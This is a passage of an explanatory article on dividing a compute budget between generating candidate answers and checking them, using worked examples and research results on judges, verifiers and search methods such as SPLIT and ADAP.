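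The change probably made Ministral a worse judge for search. The share of flawed solutions it accepted rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, a factor of about 1.4. The share of correct solutions it accepted also rose, by 6.5 percentage points, but this could offset the increase in accepted flawed solutions only if Ministral had previously accepted fewer than about 17% of correct ones.

Tools can provide a different kind of evidence. A proof checker such as Lean never accepts a wrong proof, but somebody has to write the proof in its formal language, which isn't practical for all of mathematics. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an independent check adds most where one vote would change the panel's verdict. It cites a system that polls five language models and calls a symbolic solver, which works through logical constraints exactly, only when the models split three to two. This saves computation,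 but it would miss many of the wrong MATH-500 answers, because at least six of eight judges accepted them and the vote wasn't close.

Sometimes the judge lacks the information it needs. In one test in *OSReward*, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. For tasks longer than 16 steps, the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37% and accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, because the last five screenshots weren't enough to confirm that the agent had finished. More reasoning about the same screenshots can't supply the missing evidence, so checking the computer's files and settings directly would probably help more.

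## Dividing a fixed budget between search and evaluation

More careful evaluation usually costs more, so a designer with a fixed budget has to trade it against the number of candidates. If every candidate gets the same checks, the budget covers

N = budget / (cost of generating a candidate + cost of checking it)

rounded down. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI systems, gives this formula but no general rule for the best split. Such a rule would depend on how well the system can rank candidates before checking them, how much more accurate the evaluator gets with extra computation, and what a check costs in the field concerned.

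### One check or three

Suppose that generating a candidate costs 1 and checking it once also costs 1. Three candidates in ten are good (p = 0.3), and a check accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones (τ = 0.9, f = 0.2). The system carries out the first plan it accepts. The designer can check each candidate once, or check it three times and follow the majority. If the checks err independently, the majority of three has

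τ = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

f = 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104

The extra checks nearly halve the false positive rate, but each candidate now costs 4 instead of 2. The success formula for pass/fail evaluators gives these results:

| Budget | Success with one check per candidate | Success with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 29% |
| 12 | 63% | 59% |
| 16 | 65% | 67% |
| 24 | 66% | 75% |
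| 48 | 66% | 80% |

A budget of 12 covers six candidates with single checks or three with triple checks. Six candidates already bring single checks close to their ceiling of 66%, so a larger budget hardly helps them. Triple checks have a ceiling of 80%, but with only three candidates, the evaluator rejects all of them 26% of the time. Triple checks outperform single checks once the budget reaches 16.

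This lead depends on the checks being independent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority accepts the same plans that one check would. Both methods then succeed 66% of the time at a budget of 48. At a budget of 12, triple checking lowers success to 52% because it halves the number of candidates. If the second and third checks copy the first for a random half of the candidates, triple checking reaches 72% at a budget of 48. Language-model judges are often closer to the case where all checks make the same mistakes, as with the nine judges that were worth about two independent ones.

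In the table, carrying out a bad plan also counts as no worse than finding nothing. At a budget of 12, the system carries out a bad plan 33% of the time with single checks and 15% of the time with triple checks. If the loss from a bad plan equals the gain from a good one, single checks are worth 0.63 − 0.33 = 0.30 on average, and triple checks are worth 0.45. Triple checks are better at this budget whenever the loss from a bad plan is more than about a fifth of the gain from a good one.

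Checking every candidate three times is also wasteful, because most candidates are bad and one check rejects most of those. The designer could instead give a second check only to candidates that pass the first, and accept only those that pass both. The evaluator then accepts 81% of good plans and 4% of bad ones, and a candidate uses 2 units of budget if it fails the first check and 3 otherwise. With independent errors, the success rate is 70% at a budget of 12 and 90% at 48, better than either method in the table. At a budget of 4 it is only 24%, because the system rarely has enough budget left to find another good plan after rejecting one.

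### Planning from a labelled sample

With a real evaluator, the designer doesn't know the error rates or how far the checks share their mistakes. Iyengar developed a method called SPLIT that estimates them from a pilot and then chooses how to spend the budget:

1. Generate several answers, typically 8 to 64, to each of a set of practice tasks. Record the evaluator's verdict on each answer and whether the answer is really correct.
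2. Estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the evaluator errs, how far repeated checks repeat the same mistake, and how far different generators fail on the same tasks.
3. List the ways to spend the budget. An option specifies which model or pair of models generates the answers and how many checks each answer gets, or what score it has to reach.
4. Calculate how many answers each option can afford, predict its success rate with the formula, and choose the option with the highest prediction.

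Iyengar tested SPLIT on published answers and verdicts from earlier experiments in mathematics, science, programming and software repair. The data cover 26 language models, most of them several years old, and 175 software-repair agents. In the main tests, half of the tasks served as the pilot, usually with 32 answers per task. On the other half, Iyengar compared the success rate of the option SPLIT chose with that of the best option. The difference is the regret. In every setting, at least one version of SPLIT had a regret between 0.02 and 0.8 percentage points.

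| Rule | MATH | CodeContests | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Solutions grow faster than checks | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Equal shares for all models | 16.73 | 3.62 | – | – |
| Always one judge call | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The table gives regret in percentage points, averaged over small and large budgets. A simulated evaluator judged the answers in the MATH and CodeContests columns, and language models judged those in the other two.

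### Why the fixed rules fail

Iyengar adapted the rule in the table's second row from 2025 work by Nishad Singhi and colleagues. They found that, with computation C, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution grew as C^0.39. With ten times the computation, it would be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

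The rule does badly on MATH because of the model it uses, not how it divides the budget. Iyengar's version always generates answers with the model that did best in the pilot, as does the rule of always using the strongest model. One answer from that model uses around eight times as much of the budget as one from the smaller Llama model. A budget of 4 is too small for either rule to generate a single answer, so both submit nothing, while SPLIT draws three answers from the smaller model and succeeds 36% of the time.

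This comparison makes the two rules look worse than they are, since no sensible designer would insist on a model the budget can't cover. In the other columns, neither rule loses more than 1.2 points. When Iyengar replaced the simulated evaluator for CodeContests with the real tests, SPLIT's lead over always using the strongest model was 0.3 points, which could be chance. Iyengar also notes that Singhi and colleagues studied a single generator, so the result doesn't contradict their finding.

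Fixed rules for the number of judge calls fail because extra calls improve selection on GPQA but not on MATH-500. Always making one call loses 2.6 points on GPQA. Always making nine loses even more, because it leaves too little of the budget for generating answers.

On the software-repair tasks, the right strictness depended on the number of attempts. The version of SPLIT that lets the judge's error rates differ between tasks used no check for a single attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one from four attempts onwards. It lost 0.33 points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fixed pass mark. A simpler version, which pools the error rates, lost 2.4 points. Choosing between the two versions automatically, by testing each on part of the pilot, gave a loss of 0.56 points. The range of 0.02 to 0.8 points therefore describes what a well-chosen version can achieve.

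When every model had the same price per token, the best rule on CodeContests was to choose the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost, but this rule lost 3.3 to 4.7 points when larger models cost more.

SPLIT's choices are much better than its forecasts. On MATH, the forecast for at least one option was typically wrong by about 11 points, yet the regret was only 0.54. If every option's forecast is 10 points too high, the ranking and the choice stay the same. Iyengar proves that regret is at most the forecast error for the chosen option minus the forecast error for the best one.

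Ignoring shared mistakes distorts the ranking. When Iyengar set SPLIT to treat all errors as independent, regret on MATH rose from 0.54 to 1.69 points. Combining two models shows why. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, failed on MATH problems independently, dividing the attempts between them would add 5 points. The real gain was 1.6 points, because mostly the same problems are hard for both models. A second model helps only if it does better than the first on the problems the first keeps failing.

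The budgets in these tests exclude the pilot. For MATH, the pilot used 2,048 labelled answers per model (32 answers to each of 64 problems). That is reasonable for a system that will handle many thousands of similar tasks, but not for a single important decision.

### What SPLIT leaves out

SPLIT maximises the success rate without limiting harm. It counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so at a budget of 12 in the earlier example it would choose single checks for their 63% success rate, even though they let through more than twice as many bad plans. A designer could use the same pilot to maximise successes minus a penalty for each bad plan accepted, but Iyengar didn't test this.

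The difference also matters when SPLIT is used to change the plan as results come in. Iyengar simulated this use on CodeContests from measured error rates. Stopping at the first accepted answer gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points, which matched the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

But Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes only after many failed attempts is often wrong. Moving the saved budget to unsolved tasks therefore uses it where an accepted answer is least trustworthy. This makes sense on a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers, but could be bad where wrong answers do harm.

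### More candidates or stricter checks

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose training data by varying both the number of candidates and the strictness of the check in the same experiment. A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote 8 or 32 programs for each of a set of simple competition problems. A strict check kept programs that passed all the tests, while a partial check kept those that passed at least half but not all. For each combination, they retrained the model on 900 of the kept programs and measured how often its first attempt at a new problem was correct.

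| Change | Effect on the retrained model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| From 8 to 32 candidates, partial check | +0.31 points (could be chance) |
| From 8 to 32 candidates, strict check | +1.62 points |
| From partial to strict check, 8 candidates | +2.09 points |
| From partial to strict check, 32 candidates | +3.40 points |

The strict check with 8 candidates beat the partial check with 32 by 1.78 points, using a quarter of the compute to generate and test programs. The strict check's advantage also grew with the number of candidates, probably because a larger search finds correct programs for problems the model rarely solves, and only the strict check picks them out.

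The partial check is an unusually weak baseline because it excludes every program that passes all the tests, which a real lenient check would also accept. In a related experiment with 8 candidates per problem, the strict check beat the partial check by 3.04 points, but it beat a lenient check that also accepted fully correct programs by only 0.98 points. The strict check seems reliably better, but the size of its advantage depends on how bad the alternative is.

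Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of evaluator error while keeping the number of training programs fixed. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs changed accuracy by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a quarter of the programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. The small effect of false rejections agrees with the results for pass/fail search, but it assumes that enough correct programs remain. In another experiment, where models wrote whole video games, only 73 of 888 candidates launched without errors, so a strict check would need far more candidates to collect the same number of programs.

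All these figures measure what a model learns from many accepted programs. A few wrong examples among hundreds weaken the training slightly, whereas a bad plan has its full effect when a system accepts it and carries it out. The experiment therefore supports improving precision before generating more candidates when building training data, but it is weaker evidence about how to choose a single plan.

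### When the final check is expensive

In the earlier example, a check uses as much of the budget as a candidate. Suppose it uses ten times as much, as it might when a test takes hours in a laboratory. A budget of 66 then covers six candidates with one check each or two candidates with three checks each, and single checks do better, at 63% against 48%. Even one check per candidate takes up most of the budget, so it makes sense to score the candidates first with a method that uses less of it and check only the promising ones.

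Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out which candidates deserve the expensive check. They assume that this check is always right and that the system continues until a plan passes. Suppose the best possible strategy has an expected total cost of J. Checking a candidate that has a chance h of passing costs one check and saves J with probability h, because the search can end. The check is worth making if

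h × J > cost of a check

In a hypothetical example, generating and scoring a candidate uses 1 unit of budget, and checking it uses 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score, and half of those are correct. The rest get a low score, and 2% of those are correct. If the system checks only high scorers, it generates ten candidates on average before each check, so each search and check together use 20 units and find a correct candidate half the time. The expected total to find a correct candidate is therefore J = 40 units, compared with about 162 if the system checks every candidate. A check is worthwhile if the candidate's chance of passing exceeds 10/40, or 25%, so the system is right to skip the low scorers. Checking every candidate would use less budget only if a check used less than about 0.4 units.

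A designer seldom knows these probabilities, and they differ from task to task. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose ADAP, an algorithm that works in rounds with increasing budgets. In each round it draws new candidates, then checks the highest-scoring ones among these and any left unchecked from earlier rounds. Easy tasks end in an early round, while the budget is still small. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected resource use is at most 154 times the minimum possible. That multiple is too large to usefully forecast actual resource use, but it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task.

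The researchers tested ADAP on 27 problems from a mathematics contest and 83 programming problems. They compared it with fixed rules that generate the same number of candidates and check the same number of top scorers on every problem. Checking a candidate used ten times as much of the budget as generating one.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| Average cost of the cheapest fixed rule that solved every problem | 4,597 | 3,788 |
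| Success of the best fixed rule at about ADAP's cost | 74% | 88% |
| Lowest possible cost, chosen with hindsight | 602 | 180 |

ADAP solved every problem with a much smaller budget than the fixed rules that also solved them all, by a factor of 2.5 in mathematics and 5.1 in programming. (The paper's introduction gives 2.9 and 5.5.) The comparison somewhat favors ADAP, because a fixed rule that must solve every problem has to give each one the budget that the hardest needs.

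The researchers also left out every problem that the generator never solved, including 33 of the 60 contest problems. ADAP stops only when a plan passes, so it would keep running on those problems. In practice it needs a spending limit, and any money spent on an impossible task before reaching that limit is wasted.

The design does have one safety advantage. If the quick evaluator badly overrates a plan, that plan is checked early but the final check rejects it, so the mistake wastes only one check. But if the final check also makes mistakes, a search that continues until something passes will sometimes end with a bad plan, and on a task with no good candidates it can only end with a bad plan.

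### When checking is cheaper than searching

In other tasks, finding an answer takes more work than checking one. A question might ask for a video game released in 1992 whose series meets several obscure conditions. Finding the game can take dozens of web searches, but anyone with a candidate can look up whether it meets each condition. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, using a set of such questions called BrowseComp. GLM-4.5, an open model, made about 75 calls to its search tool to find an answer and 18 to check one.

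In one comparison, GLM-4.5 generated eight answers per question and chose the most common one, which was right 35.7% of the time. Generating 32 answers instead raised accuracy to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls per question. Having the model check the original eight answers, and weighting the vote by its confidence in each, raised accuracy to 45% with about 100 more calls. Checking therefore gained about 9 points per 100 calls, compared with about 0.9 for generating more answers. Kimi K2, another open model, gained about 5 points by using 370 more calls to generate answers and about 8 points by using 77 more to check them.

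The sample had only 100 questions, so the difference between 40.8% and 45% is about four questions. The cost comparison is more convincing because the gap is large and appears in both models.

In the earlier example too, repeated checking becomes more worthwhile when checks use less of the budget. If each candidate uses 4 units and each check uses 1, a budget of 30 covers six candidates checked once or four checked three times. Triple checking then wins by 67% to 63%. When a candidate and a check use equal amounts, a budget that covers six single-checked candidates covers only three triple-checked ones, and single checking wins.

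Checking an answer isn't always much easier than finding one. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, Kimi K2 used 6.2 calls to solve a question and 5.8 to check an answer. Zeng and colleagues judged solving and checking to be about equally hard on another benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, and didn't use a separate checker there. For some tasks, checking is harder. For example, a programmer may write a working program in an afternoon that takes an expert weeks to audit for security flaws.

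A check that uses little compute can also be inaccurate. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for web research, searched well but was poor at checking answers, so GLM-4.5 checked them instead. When GLM-4.5 generated 32 answers per question itself, at least one was correct for 67% of questions, but it selected a correct answer for only 54%, even with extra compute for checking.

### Choosing a split

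A designer who has to set a budget can work through the following steps.

1. **Measure the evaluator on selected plans.** Run the search with the number of candidates it will really use and label the plans it chooses. A hundred labelled plans give the precision to within about 9 percentage points, which is usually enough to distinguish the 66% and 80% in the first example. Rare disasters take far more data. If 300 selected plans include no disaster, the designer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.
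2. **Price wrong acceptances.** If a bad plan costs c times what a good one gains, carrying out accepted plans pays only when precision is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4 the limit is 80%. Single checks fall short of it, the majority of three just breaks even, and a second check for accepted plans clears it with 90%. For c = 10 the limit is 91%, and none of the three is good enough.
3. **Compare splits on the same tasks.** The options should include using no check, checking only the most promising candidates and switching to a cheaper generator. The designer needs to know only which option is best at the prices that apply, so errors that affect all the forecasts equally do no harm.
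4. **Stop when more search adds too little.** With single checks in the first example, doubling the budget from 24 to 48 raises success by about 0.1 points. A task on which the evaluator has rejected many candidates also needs a limit, because a late acceptance is more likely to be a mistake.
5. **Measure again after any change.** A new generator, evaluator, budget or type of task can change which split is best. When Iyengar used small pilots made up of the oldest software-repair agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many faults the later agents would fix. A system that improves its plans over several rounds needs particular care. Akhbari points out that its exposure to overrated plans depends on the total number of candidates it has evaluated, so spreading the budget over more rounds need not reduce the risk, and suggests auditing the evaluator while the search is still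 running.
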